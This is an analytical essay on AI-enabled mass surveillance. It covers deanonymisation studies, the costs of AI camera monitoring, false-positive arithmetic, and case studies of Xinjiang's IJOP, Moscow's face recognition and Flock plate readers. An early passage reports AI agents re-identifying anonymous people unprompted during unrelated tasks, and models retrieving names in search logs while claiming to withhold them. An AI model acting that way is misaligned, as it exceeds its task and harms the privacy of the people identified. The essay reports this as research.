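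The test was far too small to establish that result. When true matches are so rare, 90% of the method's matches can be right only if it wrongly matches no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a true match. The test included only 5,000 such accounts, so the result presumably comes from a setting that produced no wrong matches. No errors in 5,000 tries is still compatible with a true error rate of 6 in 10,000, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the matches would be right.

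In the more recent *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used invented interviews so that they knew the right answers from the start. They generated 822 transcripts from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. They left out direct identifiers and told 15 configurations of AI models to name each interviewee. The five best configurations correctly named 47% to 48% of the interviewees. Two of these five used open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. For the six strongest configurations with web search, answers that the model marked as highly confident were right 89% to 97% of the time, so a user would have a good idea of which names to trust.

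The usual defences did poorly here too. The researchers masked names, places and organisations in a sample of transcripts that models had identified, but at least one model could still identify 85% of them. Instructions to respect privacy worked better, cutting accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already retrieved it during its search, so anyone able to read the search log could have found it.

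People in real interviews were much harder to identify. Wen and Li also tried 1,250 transcripts, released by Anthropic, of people describing how they use AI, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic has the list of names. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of people. Someone who has given a public interview, published papers or built a website leaves far more to match against than a warehouse worker who posts little online. When Lermen and colleagues looked only at 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, they judged that they had identified nine.

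An AI may also identify people without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harmless analytical task and two sets of records with some people in common. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. When the instructions explicitly asked for identification, GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20.

The researchers also examined search histories that AOL had released in 2006 with numbers in place of usernames. From 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, an agent with web access produced ten names that the researchers could confirm from public records. Once a history is linked to a name, so is every old search in it about an illness, a debt or a divorce. AOL's users could not have known in 2006 what software would be able to do with their searches twenty years later.

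### The price of watching every camera

Text is cheap to process because people write fairly little of it. Video costs more. *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026), an essay by Dwarkesh Patel of the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimates the cost of watching the whole United States. Patel assumes 100 million cameras, with one frame processed from each every ten seconds. He allows 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the small units that models break text and images into, and that companies charge for) and a price of $0.10 per million tokens, which he says is enough to use a fairly good open-weight model.

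At one frame every ten seconds and 1,000 tokens per frame, each camera produces about 3.15 billion tokens a year, which cost about $315 to process. For 100 million cameras, that comes to $31.5 billion a year, or roughly $95 per resident. Patel rounds the total to $30 billion. He assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, so by 2030 watching every corner of the country would cost less than remodelling the White House.

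The figure of 100 million cameras is uncertain but reasonable. CBS News' *Video surveillance in U.S. described as on par with China* reports an older count of 70 million by the research firm IHS Markit, which would lower the cost to $22 billion. According to Security World Market, suppliers shipped 15.4 million cameras in the US in 2024, so 100 million is six or seven years of shipments at that rate.

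The tenfold fall matters far more, because its effect compounds. In an early analysis, the research group Epoch AI found falls of between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task, but warned that the fastest might not last. Later estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running whole tests, which accounts for newer models using more tokens to reach an answer. For a fixed score, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year among the best-value models. The fall was 31-fold for the highest scores on a science test and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

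*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used nearly three years of data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that the price of a given quality fell by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. Du (2026) estimates that prices take 1.1 years to halve for the cheapest class of models, which is closest to what Patel has in mind. The table applies each rate to Patel's bill for four years.

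| Yearly fall in price | Basis | Bill in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Patel's assumption | $3 million |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure for the best-value models | $50 million |
| 3.4-fold | Zhang and colleagues, constant quality | $220 million |
| 1.9-fold | Du, cheapest class of models | $2.5 billion |
| 1.7-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lowest scores | $3.8 billion |

The last two rows probably fit best, because describing a man getting into a white van takes only modest ability and Patel starts from a cheap model, so the steepest savings have already happened. His figure for 2030 may be about a thousand times too low. But none of these studies measured video, and an operator could save a lot by skipping frames in which nothing moves. A rich government could afford even the starting price of $31.5 billion, so the speed at which prices fall mainly affects how soon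 poorer states, police forces and companies could afford the same surveillance.

Patel also prices only the model's input, leaving out its output and the transmission and storage of the images. If the model wrote a 50-token description of each frame, at an assumed $0.40 per million tokens, that would add $6.3 billion. Sending the images is easy, since one 100-kilobyte image every ten seconds needs about as much capacity as a phone call. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping thirty days of images would cost about $600 million a year, and keeping a full year of them would cost $7.6 billion.

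People also have to follow up on alerts. If each camera raises one alert a month and a person spends five minutes on it, the work takes 100 million hours a year. That requires about 56,000 full-time staff, who might cost another $5.6 billion. These additions bring the total to between $44 billion and $51 billion.

It may not be possible to buy that much AI at list price. The scheme would use about 6,000 trillion tokens a week, about 37 times the 164 trillion a week that Zhang and colleagues report all traffic on OpenRouter reached in October 2026. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, but an order this large would still compete with a large part of the world's other uses of AI.

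The biggest omission is the cost of getting access to the cameras, which has no list price. According to CBS News, American cameras are most common in private places such as shops, hotels, restaurants and offices, whereas China's government paid for a network centred on public spaces. ABI Research's *Verticalization Is Key to Video Analytics Expansion* estimates that retailers alone had 20% of US cameras in 2025. Many systems store their recordings on site. A government that wanted all the recordings would have to persuade, pay, compel or hack millions of owners, and it could hardly do so in secret.

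### What the Stasi needed people for

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, show how much labor intensive surveillance took when people had to do it. By 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, or informers, according to the BStU, the German authority that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the informers at about one in 100 East Germans. In a population of roughly 16.5 million, there was one employee for every 181 people, and one employee or informer for every 59.

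The same ratios in a country of 330 million would require 1.8 million officers and 3.8 million informers. At $100,000 each, the officers alone would cost $182 billion a year, about four times the fuller estimate for the cameras.

AI is not a close substitute for the Stasi's officers and informers, however. Officers opened letters, listened to calls and kept files, and AI could take over most of that work. But they also followed, recruited, interrogated and arrested people. Informers reported things that no file contained, such as a joke a colleague had told at dinner. A street camera cannot replace them, though a phone's microphone or a chatbot that people confide in might come closer. AI would reduce the cost of learning about people much more than the cost of acting on that knowledge.

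### When nearly everyone flagged is innocent

Suppose a government uses an AI system to look for terrorists in a population of 330 million, of whom 3,300, or one in 100,000, are terrorists. The system correctly flags 99% of them, which would be remarkable, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

The system catches 3,267 terrorists and misses 33, but it also flags about 3.3 million innocent people. Only about one in a thousand flagged people is a terrorist. If an investigator needed one day to clear each person, checking them all would take 15,000 investigators a year.

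If engineers cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the system would still wrongly flag about 33,000 innocent people, and only 9% of those flagged would be real targets.

Defenders of screening can fairly reply that the second system makes a hopeless search manageable. Being flagged raises the chance that a given person is a target from one in 100,000 to about one in eleven, and about 165 investigators could work through the list in a year. If a flag leads only to a discreet review by someone who expects it to be wrong, the harm to each innocent person may be small. But if it leads to a dawn raid or a place on a no-fly list, 33,000 innocent people suffer so that 3,267 targets can be arrested.

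The reply also assumes that the system runs once. If it checks everyone every day, and each day's errors are independent, an innocent person has a 3.6% chance of being falsely flagged at least once in a year, and nearly 12 million people would be. In practice, the system would tend to flag the same people repeatedly, such as a journalist who reads extremist websites for work, so the number of innocent people flagged would be somewhere between 33,000 and 12 million.

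Better AI can lower the error rate, but it has few examples to learn from because real cases are so rare, and each plot is different. A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and both might wrongly flag the same journalist.

This arithmetic protects people much less when the target is common. Suppose the government is looking for people who privately oppose it. If 1% of the population does, half of the people flagged by the first system, with its 1% error rate, would be opponents. If 20% does, 96% of those flagged would be opponents, so a system too inaccurate to find terrorists could still be quite good at finding dissidents.

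### How predictable are people's lives?

The best-known test of predicting what people will do, as opposed to finding out what they have done, is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a long-running study that had followed several thousand American children from birth. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years up to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction, and whether the household struggled to pay for basics. They withheld some of the outcomes to score the predictions.

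The score was R², which is 0 if a prediction does no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 if it is perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The elaborate machine-learning models did little better than a simple formula with four variables that an expert had chosen in advance.

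The challenge predates modern language models and used a small sample. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Germans Savcisens and colleagues used Danish government records on about six million people to build a model similar in design to a language model, with jobs, incomes and diagnoses in place of words. In a test group aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within four years, it correctly identified who had died and who had survived about 78% of the time. That beat the older methods they tried, but false positives are again a problem outside such a balanced group. If only 2% of people die in the period, and the model is equally accurate about both groups, only about one in fifteen of the people it predicts will die actually will.

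Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested a language model more directly in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to the model, and asked it to answer a long social survey as each person would. It matched their actual answers about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers. Simulations based only on basic demographic facts were clearly less accurate. A state that wanted the accuracy of the interview-based simulations would have to get two hours of candid conversation out of everyone.

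Opinions are easier to predict than events, because they already exist when the model makes its guess. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues went back to interview 40 of the Fragile Families households. They distinguished errors that more data or a better model could remove from errors that would remain because something important went unrecorded or happened later. A grandparent's help with homework might go unrecorded, and better records could include it, but no record available when the prediction is made could include a car crash the following spring. Better AI should steadily remove errors caused by weak models and unread files, and wider surveillance would remove some of those caused by missing facts. Neither can remove errors caused by later accidents, or by people changing their plans because they learned of the prediction.

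### Hayek's objection

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), an argument against central economic planning, gives a more general reason to doubt that any central authority could know a whole society. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought planners treated their task as a huge calculation from known facts, when the facts are actually scattered among millions of people as "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows about a half-empty vessel, and an estate agent knows about an opportunity that will be gone next week. Official statistics lose this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in ways that matter. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world use less of it without having to know why.

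Much of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot put it into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before any instrument shows it.

AI weakens parts of this argument. Shippers now record their spare capacity in databases, and a model can read the individual entries without averaging them. It can do so within seconds, which helps with facts that change quickly. Tacit knowledge also shows in what people do. Nobody gave language models the rules of grammar, but they learned to write grammatical sentences from examples of people following those rules. With enough recordings of nurses at work, a model might learn some of what the nurses cannot explain.

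Two parts of the argument still hold. First, some knowledge, like an undecided voter's choice, does not exist until somebody has to decide. A shipper may not know what price they would accept for a strange cargo until a customer makes an offer. Second, people change what they reveal when they know someone powerful is collecting it. Soviet factory managers hid spare capacity from the planners to get easier targets. Citizens who know that an AI reads their messages may reveal less in them, so more surveillance can produce worse data.

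Like Helbing's point about traffic lights, Hayek's argument concerns how well a centre can run an economy. Keeping people quiet takes much less knowledge.

### Why a poor system can still frighten people

At the height of Stalin's terror in the 1930s, the Soviet Union had roughly one secret police officer for every 5,800 people. The Stasi later had about thirty times as many relative to East Germany's population. Stalin's police knew far less about the average citizen but frightened people at least as much, partly because they arrested so many who had done nothing.

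A surveillance system can deter people as long as forbidden behaviour makes them more likely to get into trouble. Imagine one that flags 30% of people who organise protests and 5% of those who don't. No fair court could convict someone on a flag alone, but organising a protest would still make a person six times as likely to be flagged. If the system flagged people at random, staying at home would offer no protection, so nobody would have a reason to obey. A wide range of systems would be too inaccurate to use as evidence but still accurate enough to deter people. Similarly, a 35% chance of exposure would keep many whistleblowers from posting, even though it would be a poor success rate for a detective with one case to solve.

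People outside the system cannot check how well it works, so they have to judge it by what happens to people they know. If it wrongly flags 1% of the population, someone with 150 acquaintances has a 78% chance of knowing at least one person who was wrongly flagged. A chilling effect is likely whether they conclude that the system is all-seeing or that it makes terrible mistakes.

The 3.3 million false positives create a huge amount of wasted work for investigators, but they can be useful to a government that does not care about justice. An official who wants to silence a particular critic may find that the critic is already on the list, along with a reason to question them.

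## What have existing AI surveillance systems done?

Officials in Xinjiang, in north-west China, have used computer-generated lists of suspects to lock up thousands of people, most of them apparently for lawful behaviour. Police in Moscow use face recognition to find protesters, and American police search a private network of cameras that read licence plates. Intelligence agencies also use AI, but they reveal so little that outsiders mostly have to guess how. In each case, people still do much of the work that reports tend to credit to AI.

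### Xinjiang's lists of suspects

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, collects data on everyone in Xinjiang and gives officials the names of people it flags as suspicious. Most of China's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people of about 11 million, live there. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is the most detailed account of how the platform works. The group obtained the phone app that officials use with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse engineered it to find out what it prompts officials to record and investigate.

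The data come from cameras, some with face recognition, from checkpoints, and from devices that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. The platform also tracks people's use of electricity and petrol stations. Officials collect much of the rest by hand. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 of them to visit families regularly, and the app has fields for details such as the colour of a person's car and their height to the centimetre. All of this goes into a file linked to the person's national identity number.

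People can come under suspicion for using more electricity than normal, using a phone registered to someone else, or leaving their home area without police permission. The app treats 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and prompts officials to investigate people whose relatives have a new phone number. Much of this screening seems to follow simple rules. For example, officials must investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else.

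ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists that published leaked Chinese security documents in 2019, describes the platform more dramatically, as an AI that selects whole categories of people for detention. It quotes an American intelligence contractor who said that the platform substitutes AI for human judgement. The app gives little support to that description, although Human Rights Watch saw only the app and not the central system, which may do more elaborate analysis. On the present evidence, AI contributed most to the collection of data, because recognising faces across a whole region would take an impossible number of clerks, while the rules that turn the results into suspicion are few and simple.

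According to one of the leaked documents, the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious persons" in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested another 706, together about two-thirds of those flagged. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that officials put 2,096 more under preventive surveillance. The rest included people the police could not find and dead people whose identity cards someone else was using.

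When real threats are rare, most people on such a list are innocent, but officials in Xinjiang had orders to detain people unless they could rule out the suspicion. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a second leak, which names more than 2,000 detainees from the prefecture of Aksu and gives reasons for their detention. The reason given for one woman was that she had received four calls from a foreign number, and her sister answered when Human Rights Watch called it.

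The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10% of the people on the Aksu list, and accused none of that group of violence. Four in five of the group were listed because of a relative. Officials detained the rest, about 2% of the whole list, because they had downloaded or shared "extremist" material themselves. The reasons given for detaining other people included studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off their phones and being born after 1980.

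Detainees had no lawyer, no trial and no way to contest the reason for their detention. China's constitution requires prosecutors or courts to approve arrests, but administrative officials, including police, apparently decided these cases alone.

One of those officials told Human Rights Watch that local quotas led them to arrest drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and "people who are lazy", and to accuse them of extremism. Later, officials had too many alerts to check, so they asked leading questions and filled in the answers that would close the case. As a result, some of the data in the platform were largely made up. The quotas also make it hard to tell how many people would have gone to the camps without the platform, because officials found people to detain when they had places to fill.

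Specialists in classified Chinese documents judged the documents that ICIJ published to be authentic, and Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names on the Aksu list as those of close relatives. The Chinese government calls the ICIJ documents fabrications, but the detentions and the platform's part in choosing whom to detain are well established.

The government's claim of success is much weaker. It said in 2019 that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist attack. ICIJ notes that riots in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, and attacks on civilians from 2013 killed dozens. However, the government controls information about violence in the region. It also introduced the platform alongside mass internment, checkpoints and a dense network of street-corner police stations, so even if attacks did stop, nobody can say what the data analysis contributed.

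The authorities have since used the platform's data for other purposes, such as vetting applicants for police jobs and poverty aid. In 2020 the company that built the platform supplied a version to the capital of Ningxia, another region with a large Muslim minority.

### Moscow's cameras

Moscow's city government announced a face-recognition network in 2017. According to Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, the network had 160,000 cameras at the time, more than 3,000 of them connected to the recognition software. A related system called Sfera covers the metro. Both compare the faces of passers-by with stored photographs.

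The effect on protesters became clear in April 2021, after a rally for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Moscow police made few arrests on the day, and the authorities seemed to have decided to let the rally happen. Over the following days, officers came to people's homes. *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, counts at least 454 arrests in 2021 that police made after a protest rather than during it, 363 of them linked to this rally. In 2018, the group had counted 219 such arrests in 39 regions, mostly of one or two people per protest.

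One of those arrested in April was a student, Artem Pugachev, who got ten days in jail. The evidence in court was a recording from an ordinary city camera. It showed a stream of people walking down a street and froze at the moment he turned his face towards the lens.

The software scores how similar two faces are, and the police decide what to do with the score. One police report listed a score of 77.87% for an activist who had worn a medical mask. According to a lawyer whom OVD-Info consulted, no rule sets a minimum score for the police to act on. The threshold matters because a search compares one face with millions. If only one stranger in 100,000 scored above it, about 130 of Moscow's 13 million residents would be false matches.

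People could be identified even if they had never been arrested at a protest. Of 164 people who told OVD-Info that the authorities had used photographs or video against them over the April rally, only 37 had an earlier protest arrest. Where the case files showed the matching photograph, it often came from a passport, sometimes an expired one.

In 2022 Russian police began to detain people before they had done anything. OVD-Info counted at least 141 of these preventive detentions that year. Reuters found that they clustered around dates when the authorities feared protests, with 43 on Russia's National Day and 41 on its Flag Day. Reuters also interviewed 29 people stopped in the metro. All but one understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 said officials had mentioned Sfera. Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively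 detain protesters* reports that the detentions lasted between ten minutes and 18 hours.

Police officers act on these alerts, sometimes without knowing the reason for them. IPI's *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists* describes a reporter for the news outlet SOTA whom officers held for several hours and could tell only that Sfera had flagged him. His colleagues realised that the system had matched a photograph from SOTA's post about his release from an earlier detention. Human Rights Watch's *Russia: Broad Facial Recognition Use Undermines Rights* also mentions Sergey Mezhuyev, whom police detained in the metro in 2020 after a false match.

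Appeals rarely help. Reuters found 153 appeals against guilty verdicts in cases that used surveillance as evidence, and about 90% of them failed. OVD-Info (2023) reports that in July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights condemned the use of face recognition against dissidents. By then Russia had left the court's jurisdiction, and OVD-Info knew of at least 595 cases.

Russian courts and police seldom mention face recognition in writing. OVD-Info found that only six lower-court rulings in protest cases from 2021 referred to it, though some case files contain similarity scores or the name of the software. These records prove that the technology led to some of the arrests. For many other arrests, the evidence is what an officer told the person arrested, and an officer might exaggerate what the cameras can do.

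AI made a clearer difference here than in Xinjiang. Police could always arrest well-known activists, whom they knew by sight, but without AI they could not have identified an unknown student in a crowd. They also searched social media and used their own recordings, so not every later arrest depended on the cameras.

The evidence of a benefit is weak by comparison. The head of Rostec, a state-owned company, said that about 500 cameras with face recognition had led to around 180 arrests during the 2018 football World Cup. OVD-Info repeats the figure but gives no independent count of the arrests and doesn't say what the people had done. The technology has still spread quickly. According to VSquare, an investigative outlet, the chief executive of NtechLab, a supplier of the technology, said in 2023 that the company's system worked in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021.

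### Flock's licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety is a private American company whose cameras photograph passing cars and read their license plates. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that the network operates in more than 6,000 cities. Its customers include police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations. Each customer owns the data from its own cameras, and many let the police search it.

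The software compares each plate with lists of stolen cars and wanted people, including an FBI database, and alerts the police to a match. Officers can also search for where a particular car has been. Neither function predicts who will commit a crime. Plate readers existed before Flock, and its AI mainly makes them cheaper and lets officers search by a car's appearance as well as its plate.

A correct license plate reading can still lead to a wrongful stop if the list it is checked against is out of date. Sania and colleagues cite reports that national police databases are often out of date. Cameras can also misread plates. In 2023, police in Española, New Mexico, held a young woman and her 12-year-old sister at gunpoint because a Flock camera had misread a 2 as a 7.

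Deliberate misuse has mostly come from individual officers. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, used the cameras more than 200 times to follow a former girlfriend and her new partner. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman and had given her abortion as the reason. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Police records that came out later showed that his deputies had opened a death investigation over the abortion, so his explanation was incomplete at best.

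Officers have to enter a reason for each search, but Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found entries too vague to audit. They add that Flock has no way to detect abuse by its users. In *The Intercept*'s "The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable" (2026), Jason Koebler of 404 Media argues that surveillance contractors do things the government would need a warrant to do itself.

Americans can object in ways that people in Xinjiang cannot. A driver can challenge a stop in court, reporters can request search logs, and residents can press their city council to cancel its contract with Flock. Sam Biddle of The Intercept says opposition to Flock spans "the entire political spectrum". But drivers usually don't know anyone has searched for them, so most misuse probably goes unnoticed.

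### What intelligence agencies do with AI

Much less is known about how intelligence agencies use AI. Privacy International, a British campaign group, spent a year trying to find out, with a focus on the United Kingdom. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which the group published in November 2026, concludes that the agencies probably use AI to judge people's sentiments, map their relationships, track and predict their movements, and identify targets.

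This is only probable, because Britain's intelligence agencies do not have to answer freedom-of-information requests. Privacy International's full report acknowledges that it had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what AI tools can do. The agencies have confirmed only general uses. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said they used AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and find key information in large amounts of data.

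The data the AI could work on is better documented. British agencies hold "bulk personal datasets", each covering large numbers of people. A Privacy International lawyer told The Intercept (2016) that these could include medical records, financial data and petitions people had signed. She added that the agencies had admitted that most of the people in them were not suspected of anything.

The agencies also wanted to train AI on such data. Davies and Defer (2023) reported in *UK spy agencies propose weakening safeguards that limit AI training* that the agencies were lobbying the government to relax limits they considered "burdensome". The official *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) considered lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and Parliament passed such rules in 2024.

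Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* warns that AI may lead agencies to stop checking known threats and start searching everyone's data for possible ones. The fear is reasonable now that AI can read what the agencies collect, but Privacy International does not identify anyone in Britain whom an agency harmed because of an AI's mistake.

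The benefits are equally hard to check. RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, an older study by a defence think tank, found that AI can spot connections in large datasets that human analysts would miss. This finding came from consultation with officials and outside experts. That is good evidence of what they thought useful, but it does not show that AI has stopped an attack. A person who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to a special tribunal, but few people would know they had reason to complain.

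### Who controls the systems

Sania and colleagues asked which features of an AI system help people govern in an authoritarian way, and whether those features differ between democracies and autocracies. They chose six systems for which they could confirm the use of AI and find enough public documents in English. These were the IJOP, Sfera, Flock, British police vans with live facial recognition, an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud, and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to identify targets in Gaza.

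The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea through purchase, design and testing to oversight and current state. They examined sources including procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and news investigations, mostly in July and August 2025. They then noted any feature that served one of six authoritarian practices, such as punishing people in advance or keeping safeguards that don't work in practice.

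A system is centralised, as the term is used here, if the executive branch of government has real control over it and it connects many sources of data. By that definition, the IJOP and Sfera are the most centralised of the six systems, and Flock is the most fragmented. The six do not include Britain's intelligence agencies, which would probably rank fairly high because they answer to ministers and combine many datasets, although judges have to approve many of their warrants.

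Few people can block the use of a centralised surveillance system. The Moscow authorities presented Sfera, a facial recognition system, as a way to modernise fare payments, and the police could use it against protesters without asking anyone outside the government. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and intelligence work.

A fragmented system has the opposite weakness, in that nobody is clearly responsible for it. If an officer misuses Flock, the company, the police department and the homeowners' association that bought the camera can each blame the others. A city can cancel its contract, but its residents will still pass cameras in the next town.

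Human checks failed under both arrangements. The Israeli military says analysts verify Lavender's suggestions, but according to the investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each and checked only that the target was male. The one clear success was in Amsterdam, where the city tested its fraud program, found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens, and abandoned it after a series of audits.

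The comparison shows well how misuse becomes possible, but it cannot show how much harm results, because six controversial systems are not a representative sample and the researchers left the features that prevent misuse for later work. They found similar features enabling misuse in democracies and autocracies, and rightly conclude that a country's type of government does not alone determine whether a system can be misused. The type of government still matters a great deal. Flock and the IJOP both connect databases, but a driver whom police stop because of a Flock alert can get a lawyer and a trial.

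### Does surveillance change what people do?

Arrest counts do not measure how many other people stayed at home. Martin Beraja and colleagues tried to measure this in their study of face recognition in China, *AI-tocracy* (2023). They collected 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and the records of almost three million government contracts. In the quarter after unrest in an area, the local government bought considerably more face-recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras.

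It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Places that expect trouble buy more cameras, so a simple comparison could suggest that cameras cause protests. The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is beyond officials' control. In areas that had already bought a lot of face recognition, weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

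This is the best available evidence that AI surveillance suppresses protest, but it is indirect. A government that buys face recognition may also hire more police or censor more heavily. The researchers tried to rule out other explanations, such as differences in wealth, but they could not assign cameras at random. Their data on unrest also come from news reports, so an area that became better at hiding protests might appear to have had fewer.

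*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) compares Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Public security spending and arrests of political activists rose, while the provision of public goods fell. Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone fairly content when it cannot identify its opponents, but may find it cheaper to arrest a few people once it can. If that is right, surveillance can make life worse even for citizens who never think of protesting. However, most of these systems were simpler than today's AI.

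People in democracies also change their behaviour when they learn of surveillance. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, over 32 months. Midway through that period, in June 2013, newspapers began to publish Snowden's revelations. Views then fell by about 20%, and the trend changed from rising to falling, although reading the articles was legal and nobody had threatened the readers.

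The drop coincided so closely with the news that fear of surveillance is a likely cause. But interest in terrorism also rises and falls with events, and Penney had only total views, which don't show why any one person stayed away. The study also measured a response to news about surveillance, so it applies to AI systems only to the extent that people know or believe those systems exist.

The longest-lasting effects on record come from human informers. The Stasi divided East Germany into 15 districts, whose offices had some freedom to decide how heavily to spy. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore be much alike except that one had more informers. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared such counties in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021) and found that, after reunification, people from the more heavily spied-on counties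 trusted other people and institutions less. They also earned less, were unemployed more and were less likely to be self-employed.

The border comparison is fairly convincing evidence that spying caused the difference. It is unclear whether AI surveillance would have the same effect. East Germans had to wonder which of their friends were informers, and cameras don't create that suspicion. But people can sometimes guess who an informer is and keep quiet around them, which doesn't protect them if their phones are recording what they say.

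### Does it reduce or solve crime?

Defenders of surveillance can cite a good deal of research on ordinary cameras. In *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (2019), Eric Piza and colleagues combined 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras, compared with similar places without them. The effect was largest in car parks and unclear for violent crime. Cameras worked better when someone watched them actively. AI could make this much cheaper, but very few of the schemes used any AI.

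Cameras also help to solve crimes. Matthew Ashby's *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (2017) examined 251,195 crimes on Britain's railways. Investigators had useful footage in 29% of cases and solved those cases more often. But railways have unusually many cameras, and the police may look harder for footage when they already think they can solve a case.

The evidence on licence-plate readers is mixed. Cynthia Lum and colleagues (2011) ran a randomised trial across 30 crime hot spots in two neighbouring jurisdictions in Virginia. Police patrolled some hot spots with plate readers and policed the others as usual. The trial found no detectable reduction in crime, but it used only a few patrol cars, and Flock's fixed cameras scan far more traffic. Flock says, based on its own study, that its technology helps to solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States.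 404 Media reported that an academic who oversaw the study later had concerns about it.

In December 2025, a gunman killed two students at Brown University in Rhode Island and escaped. A member of the public described a suspicious car, and the police used more than 70 Flock cameras to look for it. The search led them to a rental record and a name. The cameras made the search fast, but they were useful only because someone had told the police what to look for.

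Face recognition has the best reported results of any AI surveillance system. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live face-recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and led to 962 arrests. Ten of about 2,000 alerts were false. Recognizing wanted people is much easier than searching for unknown terrorists, because the software only has to compare each face with a list, and an officer can check a match within minutes.

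Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. The figures, which come from the police, don't show how many of the wanted people officers would have caught anyway, or whether crime fell. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, 2024) compared 268 cities over 24 years and linked the technology to lower rates of serious violence. But cities choose when to adopt it and often change other police methods at the same time, so the link may not be causal.

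There is strong evidence that face recognition helps to find wanted people, but only weak evidence that it prevents crime. Accuracy alone is no safeguard against misuse, because the software works equally well whoever is on the watchlist. London's police put suspected robbers and sex offenders on their list, while Moscow's police used the same kind of matching to find Artem Pugachev.

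## How could knowledge of everyone become lasting control?

Rulers have lost power despite knowing a great deal about their opponents. In June 1989, the Stasi reported that about 2,500 people were active in East German opposition groups, including a hard core of about 60. By the end of the year, the ruling party had lost control of the country.

The fear is that AI could complete a series of steps that the Stasi could not. Rulers would use records to identify who was organising and act early against those few people. Others would notice and fall silent, so the opposition could no longer coordinate. AI would then replace the officials and soldiers whose refusal once limited what rulers could do. There is decent evidence for the early steps and some evidence that surveillance hinders coordination. The replacement of officials and soldiers is still conjecture, and control is unlikely to become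 permanent without it.

### Stopping a protest before it starts

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), a study of the East European revolutions, the economist Timur Kuran explained why a few people can matter so much. He assumed that each person has a threshold, the amount of open opposition they need to see before joining in. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first protests alone, which brings out the second. Two protesters bring out the third, and soon all ten are protesting.

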